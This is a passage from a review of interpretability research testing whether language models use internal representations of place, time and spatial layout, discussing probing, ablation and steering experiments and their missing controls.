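Three towns spaced evenly along a straight road are enough to show what follows. Suppose M is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two end towns:

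M =
| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The directions in which the towns' vectors differ most come from the eigenvectors of this table, the patterns that multiplying by M only rescales. One of them is v = (1, 0, −1). The first row gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the second 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the third 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so Mv = 0.75v. Once the average vector is subtracted, this is the strongest pattern left, and its entries are the towns' positions along the road, measured from the middle. A linear probe could read those positions perfectly from vectors built only from word counts.

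With more places, the patterns become waves, and the slowest-varying waves are the strongest. A probe can add up these waves to approximate a coordinate, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. For places on a regular grid, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe on the r strongest patterns shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. A map has two dimensions, so halving the squared error takes about four times as many patterns.

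Real places do not lie on a grid, so for the 48 contiguous US states they computed the patterns numerically from the distances between the states' centres. The strongest patterns resembled those in word embeddings and in the activations of a large language model. The theory strictly covers only word embeddings, but it explains Barenholtz's result and why researchers find the map wherever they look for it. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models without intervening on the map. In every model, they decoded the latitudes and longitudes of 45 world cities with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68. The R² was close to zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

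Finding the map in an eighteenth model would therefore add little. Karkada and colleagues explain where such geometry comes from and expect models to use it, but training could also produce a map as a by-product of word statistics without the model ever using it.

### Two space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark made one attempt to test whether the model uses this information. They looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several whose values track the location of places. In Llama-2 7B, they set one such neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text, and recorded how much the loss rose on each next token. They list the ten contexts with the largest increases for each of two such neurons.

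For the first neuron, all ten contexts are about climate. The largest rise in loss, 2.1, came just before the code for a tropical savanna climate in an article about a place called Bom Jesus. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so this rise means the probability fell to about an eighth of what it had been. For the second neuron, the correct continuation was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts, and "Western" or "Southern" in two more.

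The ten contexts are unlikely to all be about climate by coincidence. But any neuron has ten contexts where removing it does the most harm, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect of removing these neurons, or the effect of removing others from the same layer. The contexts also fit a simpler explanation, since a neuron that responds to tropical places would track latitude fairly well, and one that responds to Europe would track longitude, without either being part of a coordinate system. Under the grades of evidence set out earlier, this result counts as disruption, shown only in a handful of selected sentences.

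A time neuron from the same paper got a more direct test, in which they fixed its value and watched the predicted decade change.

### The distance test

Soon after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that researchers had known for years that text contains traces of geography, and that a correlation with location is not a model of the world that a system can reason with. He also passed on a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, so Davis proposed asking the language model for the distance between one of those cities and a city in the right place. If the model uses the map, it should give the distance from the point in the ocean, but Davis bet at very long odds that it wouldn't.

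This is a good test because it checks a specific prediction, but a correct answer would be hard to interpret. The model could represent the city's position accurately and the probe could still place it in the ocean. Penalised regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average position of the training places. For a list drawn from English Wikipedia, with many places in North America and Europe, that average may well lie towards the Atlantic.

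An experimenter could avoid the problem by shifting the model's representation of Madrid ten degrees to the east. If the model works out distances from positions, its answer for Madrid to Rome should fall from about 1,370 to about 550 km, and its answer for Madrid to Lisbon should rise from about 500 to about 1,330 km. Its answer about who Madrid's mayor is should stay the same. Stored phrases about Madrid would be unlikely to produce all three results.

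Marcus reports that Davis also objects to the probe treating longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees. This puts Fiji and Samoa, which are neighbours in the Pacific, at opposite ends of the line.

### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

Chen, Gan and colleagues responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper with *More than Correlation* (2023), in which they intervened on coordinates directly. They used two smaller models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), and cities from 100 countries. They trained some probes to minimize the error in degrees and others to minimize the distance over the surface of the globe, which treats Fiji and Samoa as close despite their very different longitudes.

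To edit a city, they used the probe's gradient. Let L be the probe's error relative to some target location. Each step changes the activations h in the direction that reduces this error fastest:

h → h − ∂L/∂h

If the target is the city's true location, repeated steps move the probe's prediction closer to it, and reversing the sign of the steps moves the prediction farther away. With a linear probe, every step is a combination of the probe's latitude and longitude directions, so this amounts to steering with those directions until the prediction reaches the target.

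The first test used a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Editing an intermediate layer towards the true locations steadily raised the classifier's accuracy, while editing away from them lowered it. Random noise made no difference, which suggests that the coordinate directions have some special connection to the country.

Chen and colleagues then moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina, Brazil and other South American countries went up, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea went down. The shift was too small to change the answer from Japan. They take the orderly pattern across whole regions as evidence that the model has learned an internal map.

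However, the four country features from the start of this section would give the same pattern. Tokyo is (1, 0, 0, 0) in that model, and the probe reads its longitude as 140. To bring the reading to −60, gradient steps subtract about 0.0047 times w, which gives

(0.34, −0.61, 0.28, 0.23)

Argentina and Brazil have gone up and Japan and South Korea have gone down, though Japan is still the highest of the four. This happens even though the model contains no positions. The geography is in the probe's weights, and the edit writes it into the model.

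The classifier is also a poor substitute for the model's own output. It shows that an edit in the middle of the network has an effect at the end that a trained readout can detect, but that effect might not influence which word GPT-Neo produces.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the model's predictions. The prompt gave the name of a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of". They edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12 for 80 steps and checked whether the model predicted the right country.

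| Edit at layer 12 | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Mean change in the correct word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Moving towards the truth helped with fewer than two cities in a thousand. The gain was small but consistent enough over 100 repetitions to be statistically significant. Moving away from the truth reduced accuracy to almost zero.

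Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates made little difference because GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. But if the 0.496 drop they report took accuracy to almost zero, the model had been getting about half the cities wrong, which counts against this explanation. Accurate coordinates should help the model name the country of a city it doesn't know well, provided it uses coordinates to do so.

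The editing procedure may account for much of the asymmetry. For a linear probe of latitude alone, trained on squared error, each step towards the truth multiplies the probe's error by 1 − k, and each step away multiplies it by 1 + k, where k depends on the size of the steps and of the probe's weights. If k is 0.05 and the reading starts 2 degrees off, 80 steps towards the truth move the reading by almost 2 degrees, and further steps would barely change it. Eighty steps away multiply the error by about 50 and move the reading by 97 degrees, and the error would keep growing with more steps. After so many steps away from the truth, the activations may be far from anything the network produces when processing text, and the model might then fail at any question about the city.

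A random shift of the same length at layer 12 would have helped to settle this. Chen and colleagues report random noise for the classifier but not for the next-word test. They also don't report shifting a city's representation toward another country in that test to see whether the model then names that country. They leave the effect on questions unrelated to geography to future work.

Neither effect is good evidence that GPT-Neo uses a city's coordinates to identify its country. The large effect is a disruption measured without the most important control, and the small one is a shift of a hundredth of a logit.

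### Larger and smaller numbers

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, got much larger effects by asking models for the numbers themselves. They asked questions such as "What is the longitude of Cambridge?" and similar ones about latitude, population, elevation and people's birth years, and told the models to answer with a single word.

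They used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the number the model gives, whether or not that number is correct. After fitting on 1,000 well-known people or places per property, they took 100 new ones and pushed their activations along one direction at a time, at five adjacent layers, in 80 steps that covered the range found in the fitting data. They measured success by the Spearman correlation between the size of the push and the number in the answer, which is 1 if every larger push gives a larger number and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

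In Llama-2 13B, the results varied a good deal between properties:

| Property | R² of the readout | Correlation between push and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.79 or more | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 or more | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 or more | 0.55 |

Of these properties, elevation was the easiest to change even though it was the hardest to decode, and longitude was the hardest to change despite being easy to decode. This is a small example of the gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information the model causally uses. However, part of longitude's low score may come from the jump at 180 degrees, where pushing a place east should change its longitude from a large positive number to a large negative one.

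The correlation measures whether the answers are in the right order, so it can be high even when the answers are implausible. The interventions fell well short of controlling the model's answers. Pushing the representation of Zittau, a German town, along the population direction changed the answer from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. Answers also tended to stay the same over many steps and then jump to another familiar number.

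Side effects are a bigger problem. Heinzerling and Inui pushed along the direction for one property and asked about another. In Llama-2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, it was 0.65 and 0.53, so a push meant for one property changed the others almost as much. Some of this is expected, since someone born later should also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui think that properties may share a general direction from small to large numbers, especially in the smaller model. Pushing a city along such a direction would make the model state a higher longitude without changing where the model represents the city as being.

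Asking a model to compare two places would be a better test because the answer contains no number. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) used yes-or-no questions that compare people's birth and death years and places' latitudes. It reports that intervening on the relevant subspaces, found by the same kind of regression, changed the answers. The latitude result is weaker evidence that the model uses such a representation to compare places correctly, because it got only 56% of the latitude questions right, against about 75% for birth and death years. Guessing would give about 50% if the two answers were equally common.

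The best result for coordinates so far is a shift in the stated longitude, with tentative evidence of transfer for latitude. None of these experiments changed a city's represented location and then checked its distances to several other cities.

### Other ways to edit geography

Moving activations along a single linear direction may be the wrong way to change a model's representation of places. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations for city names and tested them on administrative areas from regions the probes had not seen. It then edited the activations in two ways. Replacing the model's full internal state for a relation, such as how density falls with distance from a city's centre, changed the output consistently, but pushing along the one-dimensional direction from the population probe did not.

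The shape of the map could explain such failures. Karkada and colleagues describe geographic representations as curved sheets, so a straight line between two distant cities would leave the sheet and pass through activations that correspond to no city. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B with days of the week, months, letters and ages. When they moved the activations in a straight line from one answer to another, the model's probabilities jumped between answers that are not neighbours, but when they followed a curve fitted to the natural activations, the probabilities passed through the answers in between, in order. They did not test geography. The equivalent experiment would move Lisbon's activation along the sheet to Warsaw's and check whether the model places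 the city in Spain, France and Germany on the way.

The most recent causal study of geography examines distances stated in the prompt and does not intervene on the model's stored positions of cities. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B sentences that place one of 249 British towns between five and a thousand miles from an unnamed city. They patched in activations from a sentence that says the town is "near" the city, and measured whether the model's predictions for the city's name became more like those for "near".

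The strongest effects came in the first layers, at the last word of the quantity, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". Longer distances generally gave larger effects, except for "a hundred" and "a thousand" miles, which De Sabbata and colleagues suggest the model may take less literally. The early effect is probably just the loss of the number, since patching there overwrites the word before the model has done much with it. The patched activations also don't line up word for word, because "near" is one token and "two hundred miles from" is several. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results locate where a stated distance enters the computation, but can't show whether the model compares it with a map.

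### Toronto and Portland

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on 17 kinds of geographic question. Given coordinates and asked for the city, the models named the right country 59–97% of the time but the right city only 1–23% of the time. When the city was wrong, it was still in the right country four times out of five. Shifting the coordinates by up to a kilometre made little difference, so the models were not simply relying on memorised strings of digits.

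Truong and colleagues also used a set of 22 questions about compass directions between cities, which Fulman and colleagues had designed to expose biases known from human geography. Portland, Oregon, is further north than Toronto (45.5 degrees against 43.7), but some models put Toronto further north, presumably because Canada is north of the United States. When Truong and colleagues added the coordinates to the prompt, accuracy on questions of this kind rose from 70% to 100%.

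Models could therefore compare two latitudes correctly when the prompt included them. Without them, the models answered according to the cities' countries, as a model with only country features would. This fits the view that a language model can contain a decodable map but answer from something simpler. The model's map could also just be slightly wrong. The two cities are less than two degrees apart, and a probe with an R² of 0.9 on a world map can easily be off by more than that.

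Probing the same model that gives the answer would help to distinguish these. If a reliable probe places Portland further north than Toronto but the model's answer is Toronto, the answer is not based on the position the probe reads. This would be a version of Davis's distance test that does not need a city in the Atlantic, and it would work on any open model that makes the mistake.

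## When things happened

The location of a city is a single notion, so a probe for it has a clear target. "Time" covers several notions, and papers about time in language models often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Four of them matter here:

- The date of an event. "Bohemian Rhapsody" came out in 1975, whether or not a prompt mentions the year.
- A date in the text, such as the year in "In 1999, the president of France was" or the day in "Two days from Monday is".
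- The style of an era. "Thou hast" suggests Shakespeare's time, whatever the sentence is about.
- The time horizon of a plan, which differs between saving money "this afternoon" and "in five years".

Recalling when something happened, reading a year in the prompt and writing in the style of a period are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It has to recall the date of a song from training, while a year in the prompt only has to be read. It could also write good Shakespearean English about smartphones. Of the three, the date of an event is the closest counterpart to the location of a city.

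Probes recover dates about as well as they recover places. On the largest Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark reached an R² of 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books, 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.746 for the publication dates of news headlines. Leaving a whole decade of songs, films and books out of the probe's training data raised the proximity error only from 0.105 to 0.122, whereas leaving out a country had more than doubled it. This difference may have more to do with dates lying on a line than with the model. Most missing decades have neighbours on both sides, so a probe can place the 1980s using features that they share with the 1970s and 1990s. Leaving out a type of work, such as books, raised the error more, from 0.159 to 0.271, though the probe still put the works in roughly the right order.

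### One neuron and three titles

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a single neuron could change the date a model predicts. In layer 19 of Llama-2 7B, they found that the activation of neuron 3610 has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19". Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token gives the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens.

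They did this for one famous song, one film and one book, and changing this neuron was enough to change the predicted decade in all three cases. The result comes close to control because the model's top answer changed, not just its probabilities. For comparison, they ran the same sweep on nine other neurons in the layer, which they call random but which are the first nine by number.

The test used only three titles, and it does not distinguish an effect on dates from an effect on digits. The researchers held the neuron fixed on the final "19" as well as on the title, with about a dozen layers left before the output. A neuron that raised "9" and lowered "6" after any "19" would give the same result, even if it had nothing to do with the song. A prompt such as "The room number is 19" would have been a useful check.

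Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated this time neuron, using the same method as for the space neurons. In the ten contexts where the loss rose most, only two of the correct tokens were digits of a year, such as the "7" in a date range beginning "1958–19". Seven were parts of titles, such as the album that a single came from. For another time neuron, in layer 18, nine of the ten were parts of titles and none was a date. Most of these came from pop and country music of the early 1990s. The largest rise was 2.25, so the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

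The model could be using dates here. If a single came out in November 1992, the year helps pick the right album from a singer's catalogue. But a neuron that responds to early-1990s pop music would produce the same list. Several of the sentences also state the release date just before the title, so the list doesn't separate the date of an event from a date in the text. As with the space neurons, the evidence is disruption in a few selected sentences.

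### A curve through the decades

Editing a single neuron is a crude way to change the date a model represents, and so is editing along a single direction if the model stores dates along a curve. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for such a curve in Llama-2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of songs, films and books.

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, the year z. Modell's Manifold Probe chooses the target too. It looks for a function of the year, f(z), and weights w that make the following sum as small as possible over all works:

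Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on a wiggly f

Here xᵢ is the activation vector for work i. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would always fit perfectly. The method finds the best such function, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. These functions are the features of a date that a linear readout can recover.

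The method then works out how the activations move as each feature changes. A regression of the activations on f₁ gives a direction u₁, a regression on f₂ gives u₂, and the sum

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z)

traces a curve as z runs from 1950 to 2020.

Three works, from 1960, 1985 and 2010, are enough to show why this could matter. The year itself, rescaled, gives the feature f₁ = (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A second feature, f₂ = (0.71, −1.41, 0.71), separates the middle of the period from its ends. With u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the curve passes through

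(−1.22, 0.71), (0, −1.41) and (1.22, 0.71)

which is a V shape. A straight line from 1960 to 2010 passes through (0, 0.71), far from the work of 1985. An ordinary probe for the year uses only the first entry and would miss the bend.

In layer 16 of Llama-2, the most predictable feature was almost exactly the year. When Modell rotated the top five features to make each as localised as possible, the rotated features separated the decades, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new works. The same procedure on places in the United States gave features for individual states. So the worry about country features applies to dates too, because a model with one feature for "the sixties" and another for "the seventies" would also produce a curve.

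To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell took 1,400 new works, 200 from each decade, and put each into a prompt that the model should complete with the release year. At the last token of the title, he changed the activations to

x → x + αφ(z)

with α = 100. He repeated this at each of the 32 layers for each of 70 target years, or 2,240 times per prompt. An edit succeeded to the extent that the model gave probability to years within two years of the target. A model that spread its guesses evenly from 1945 to 2025 would score about 6%.

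Edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and their success also depended heavily on the target year. Success fell sharply after layer 15. From layer 20 on, the steered model did no better than the unsteered one, even though the date is as decodable in those layers as in the middle of the network. Presumably, information about the date has already moved from the title to the later words of the prompt by then, so editing the title's activations no longer works.

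This is a shift, and Modell claims only "some success" for it. His plot of single-year probabilities uses a colour scale that stops at 0.1. He compares the steered runs with unsteered ones, but not with equally large steering in random directions or along the ordinary year direction. The experiment therefore does not show that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line.

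The push is also oddly strong. By the method's definitions, φ(z) is roughly the difference between the average activation for works from year z and the average for all works. Adding it once should therefore be about enough, but Modell added it a hundred times over. In the example with three works, steering to 1985 would add (0, −141), although no work lies more than 1.42 from the centre. The steered state is then far from the curve, and only lies in the same direction from the centre as the curve's point for that year. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the push didn't simply break it. But the push probably produced states that no title produces, and the model may have reached its answer by a route it does not normally take.

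### Age and order

Modell measured only the release year that the model states. Neither he nor Gurnee and Tegmark checked for transfer, meaning whether a changed date carries over to other questions.

Such a test would be easy to design. If an edit moves the release of "Bohemian Rhapsody" from 1975 to 1995, the model should give the song's age in 2000 as 5 years, not 25. It should also place the song after Michael Jackson's "Thriller" (1982) and still name Freddie Mercury as the songwriter. The age question is especially useful because Heinzerling and Inui suspected that pushes along their numeric directions partly move the model towards larger numbers in general. Such a push would raise both the year and the age in the model's answers, whereas a real change of date would raise the year and lower the age.

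The nearest existing evidence comes from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, which changed how language models compared people's birth and death years. This is tentative evidence of transfer in judgments of chronological order, but the study did not first set a person's date to a chosen year and then check what followed from it.

### Weekdays and months

Calendar questions require a model to calculate with time, but the date is given in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". The activations for the starting day or month form a circle when projected onto the two directions along which they vary most.

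A model could use the circle to calculate by adding angles. If January is at 30 degrees, February at 60 and so on, August is at 240. Six months later is half a turn further, at 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or February. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic use periodic representations, and Engels and colleagues took the calendar tasks as evidence that the circle is a basic unit of the models' computation. However, GPT-2 also has the circles and fails both tasks, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

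Llama may not calculate with the circle of months either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal analysis to trace how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions, and found that it adds ordinary numbers in base 10. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 to 8 and gets 14. The model converts this sum back to a position on the circle, February, only in late layers. It uses the same addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Calculating on the circle would give the same answer, so neither the presence of a circle nor a correct answer shows which method a model uses. In Llama, editing the circle at the word "August" would change the input to a sum that the model computes in another format.

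Wurgaft and colleagues' steering moved the predicted answer through the days or months in order, which comes close to controlling the stated date. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions what the path between the days means. Researchers infer the ring from seven points, one for each day, and then draw a smooth curve through them. No word stands for a day halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so ordinary text can't be used to check the curve between the points.

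A model's accuracy on these tasks also limits how well an edit can work. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies on the weekday prompts of 86% for a Llama model, 77% for a Qwen model and 59% for a Mistral model, even when only the seven day names count as possible answers. Even if an edit changed the starting day perfectly, the Mistral model would still often name the wrong day.

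### Years in the question

The right answer to a question such as "who is the president of France" can also depend on a year given in the prompt. In *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues looked for attention heads that use the year to select the right fact. They set individual heads to zero and measured accuracy on facts that change over time, facts that don't, and general trivia questions.

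In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, zeroing one head lowered accuracy on changing facts from 22.4% to 19.8% and left the other two scores almost unchanged. Zeroing another of the identified heads lowered accuracy on changing facts from 35.4% to 26.0%, while accuracy on unchanging facts rose slightly, from 59.8% to 60.6%. The disruption is fairly specific to changing facts, but it is partial. Even in the second case, nearly three quarters of the accuracy on changing facts remained, so a large part of the model's ability to find the right fact does not depend on that head.

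Park and colleagues establish specificity by comparing kinds of question. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes a careful way to compare kinds of head, which is a separate control. The researchers divide the facts into five groups so that they can choose heads using some facts and test them on others. They compare each head they remove with a random one from the same layer that normally contributes about as much to the output. They also remove only what a head carries from the last token of the subject to the end of the prompt. These controls make it much harder to attribute a drop in accuracy to general damage.

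*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) shows why removing chosen features should be compared with removing random ones. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that splits the layer's work into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the features that many time periods share stopped the model from tying its answers to the requested time, and probability moved to answers that were right for no period. Removing random features also lowered the overall score for answers, but it left that tie intact. The loss of the tie is therefore evidence of a specific disruption to how the model handles time, while the lower score is only weak evidence of one.

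A model has to assemble a date from tokens before it can use it. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 splits "October 10, 2034" into "October", a comma and six separate digits, and it splits the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this fragmentation or the model's internal representation of time better predicts its accuracy on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events and dates. They tested 20 models in five languages, and measured the representation by how well a linear probe recovers the year, month and day from the activations.

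In Hausa, accuracy on date arithmetic fell as fragmentation rose (a correlation of −0.97), but in English the link was weak (−0.17). The probe's R² correlated with accuracy across models at 0.77 in English but only 0.10 in Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models have seen enough fragmented English dates to put them back together, so their accuracy in English is limited by the quality of the internal timeline instead. Despite the paper's title, they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. More or better training may well give a model both a cleaner timeline and better arithmetic, even if it doesn't use the timeline to do the arithmetic. The finding falls outside the four grades of evidence because it doesn't come from an intervention.

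### Writing like another century

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters towards Old, Middle and Early Modern English and the corresponding periods of Chinese. When they asked a steered model how to live a good life, its answer used the vocabulary and spelling of the chosen period, such as "thou shalt" for Early Modern English.

Each steering vector was the model's average activations on a set of tasks done in the persona of someone from a given era, minus its average activations on the same tasks in a modern persona. Some versions also mixed in activations from real historical texts, or fitted a curve through the eras. The steering strength was 5–15% of the length of the activation vector.

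This is control over style, but An and colleagues argue that steering also restricts the model's knowledge, which would be a form of transfer. They prompted the steered models to list things such as philosophers or inventions and measured leakage, the share that came from after the target era. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, leakage was 0.338 with the simplest vectors and 0.260 with the curve. The standard deviations were 0.357 and 0.319, so the difference is small compared with the variation between answers. In the other three models, the curve did not give the lowest leakage. The tables compare steering methods with each other but not with the unsteered model.

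Low leakage alone is not a sign of historical knowledge, because an answer that lists no items also has zero leakage. The second score, precision, is the share of items from the target era or earlier, so leakage and precision should add up to 1 for any answer that lists at least one item. They add up to 0.87 for the curve and 0.70 for the simplest vectors. When the researchers steered Qwen with a vector from the other language, leakage was only 0.168, but precision was 0.275, for a total of 0.443. These totals are probably below 1 because many answers contained no item that could be dated.

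Removing the main style directions from the steering vectors, to separate style from knowledge, reduced leakage in Qwen a little further, from 0.193 to 0.169 on the prompts for this test. This suggests that part of the effect does not depend on old-fashioned wording. In Google's Gemma 2, leakage rose with every method. Adding the Old English vector to a Chinese prompt made the model answer in Old English, so the vector encodes a language as well as a period. The vectors also come from personas, so they may encode an instruction to play a role. A model playing a medieval scribe could avoid mentioning telephones without representing when they were invented.

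### Plans for this afternoon and for the next decade

Time horizons concern the future and often involve no specific date. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) compared sentences such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" with versions ending "in five years". It also used sentences in which only the activity implies the horizon, such as paying a utility bill or planning an estate. In seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished short horizons from long ones with about 99% accuracy.

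Across ten horizons from one day to five hundred years, the average position along the probe's direction grew roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, with an average R² above 0.9 in every model. Gupta and Shenk compare this to the way human perception compresses large quantities. But the ten horizons are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a fit to the logarithm is hard to distinguish from a fit to their rank order. By Gupta and Shenk's own threshold, the advantage of the logarithm over rank order was inconclusive in all seven models, although it had the same sign in nearly every layer.

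They then moved activations from short to long, either in a straight line or along a curve through the ten horizons, and concluded that the straight line is sufficient. In nine of fourteen combinations of model and sentence type, the two paths were practically indistinguishable by a measure of how natural the results look. That measure uses a probe at the final layer, not text the model wrote. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight lines skip intermediate answers, but this probe cannot detect that because it distinguishes only short from long. The experiment shows that the effect of an edit at one layer persists to the last layer, but not that the edit would change the model's advice.

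A separate patching experiment did measure the model's output. At each layer, the researchers took a run with a short horizon and changed only its position along the direction d from short to long, setting it to the value from a run with a long horizon:

h_short → h_short + [(h_long − h_short)·d] d

This changed next-word probabilities in six of the seven models. The effect was practically zero in Llama-3.1-8B, which may reflect a different encoding or a fault in the run. The measure recorded how much the probabilities changed but not in which direction, so the effect in the other six models can't be graded as a shift.

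The clearest result is about attention heads. Gupta and Shenk ranked every head twice, by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from its output and by how much patching it changed the model's behaviour. With explicit time phrases, the top ten heads in the two rankings did not overlap in six models and shared one head in the seventh. Two random sets of ten would rarely overlap either, since the models have hundreds of heads or more. Probe accuracy therefore does not help to locate the heads that affect behaviour, but the result does not show that the models keep readable and influential heads separate. Probes read the horizon from most heads with over 90% accuracy, so a high score is a poor reason to single out a head.

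*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between layers, and did check what the model chooses. In Qwen3-4B, a probe for whether the model prefers short-term or long-term options was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering there had little effect. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, roughly the difference between choosing it 54% and 80% of the time. In open-ended answers, the model moved from dealing with immediate problems to talking about strategy. Stronger steering degraded the text. This is a shift in preference, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive".

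They also tested whether the unsteered model applies a time horizon. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The money was needed by a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The model's activations arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, yet about half the time it chose the larger sum, depending mostly on which option came first. Of the 29 other models they tested, only the strongest commercial ones chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time.

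## Layouts and structures described in the prompt

A prompt can describe an arrangement found only in that prompt, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. A layout representation is a pattern in the model's activations that varies with this arrangement. The model can work out the cup's position from the prompt alone, whereas it has to recall Madrid's position from training. Because the researchers wrote the prompt, they know the true arrangement exactly, just as they know the board state in Othello.

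The positions of objects imply spatial relations that the prompt does not state. For example, if the table is at (0, 0), the cup at (0, 1) and the book at (−1, 1), then the table is below the cup, and the book is up and to the left of the table. A list of which object is in which box does not imply spatial relations of this kind.

The activations could also just record that the word "above" occurred. This is easy to mistake for a layout because the word and the arrangement usually, but not always, go together. For example, "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup" describe the same arrangement in different words, while "The table is above the cup" uses the words of the first sentence to describe the opposite arrangement.

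### Cups above tables

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a spatial layout in Llama-3.2-3B. They generated sentences like "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six spatial relations, and recorded the residual stream at the last word. Linear probes identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers tested. But the relation is one of the words in the sentence, so this only shows that information about that word is still available at the last word.

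When the researchers projected the six probe directions onto the three directions along which they vary most, "left" pointed opposite to "right", "above" to "below", and "in front" to "behind". This arrangement resembles ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs were less consistently opposite in the full activation space. At layer 24, "left" was within 15 degrees of the opposite of "right", but "above" was 63 degrees from the opposite of "below", and "in front" was 84 degrees from the opposite of "behind", which makes those last two directions almost perpendicular.

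The projection itself can create some of this opposition. Any two vectors of equal length get opposite values when projected onto the direction of their difference. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their dot products with their difference, (1, −1), are +1 and −1.

In the projection, the directions also add up as positions would. The sum of "above" and "right" was 7 degrees from the direction for "diagonally above and to the right", though the angle was 67 degrees in the full space. But the diagonal sentences contain both words, so a representation of words could add up in the same way. The second object's activations also roughly mirrored the first object's, as they should if the table is below the cup. This is better evidence for a layout, but it comes only from decoding.

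Tehenan and colleagues then steered the model. They asked it to name the direction in which an object lay, added the vector for a chosen relation at the final token before the answer, and checked whether the answer contained the chosen word. They ran 100 trials per relation:

| Relation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
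| Behind | 5% |

The overall rate was 74.3%, or 88.2% without "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse. "To the left of" also has several words and never failed. The weak opposition between "in front" and "behind" in the full space may be part of the reason, although "above" and "below" were also far from exact opposites and steering them always worked.

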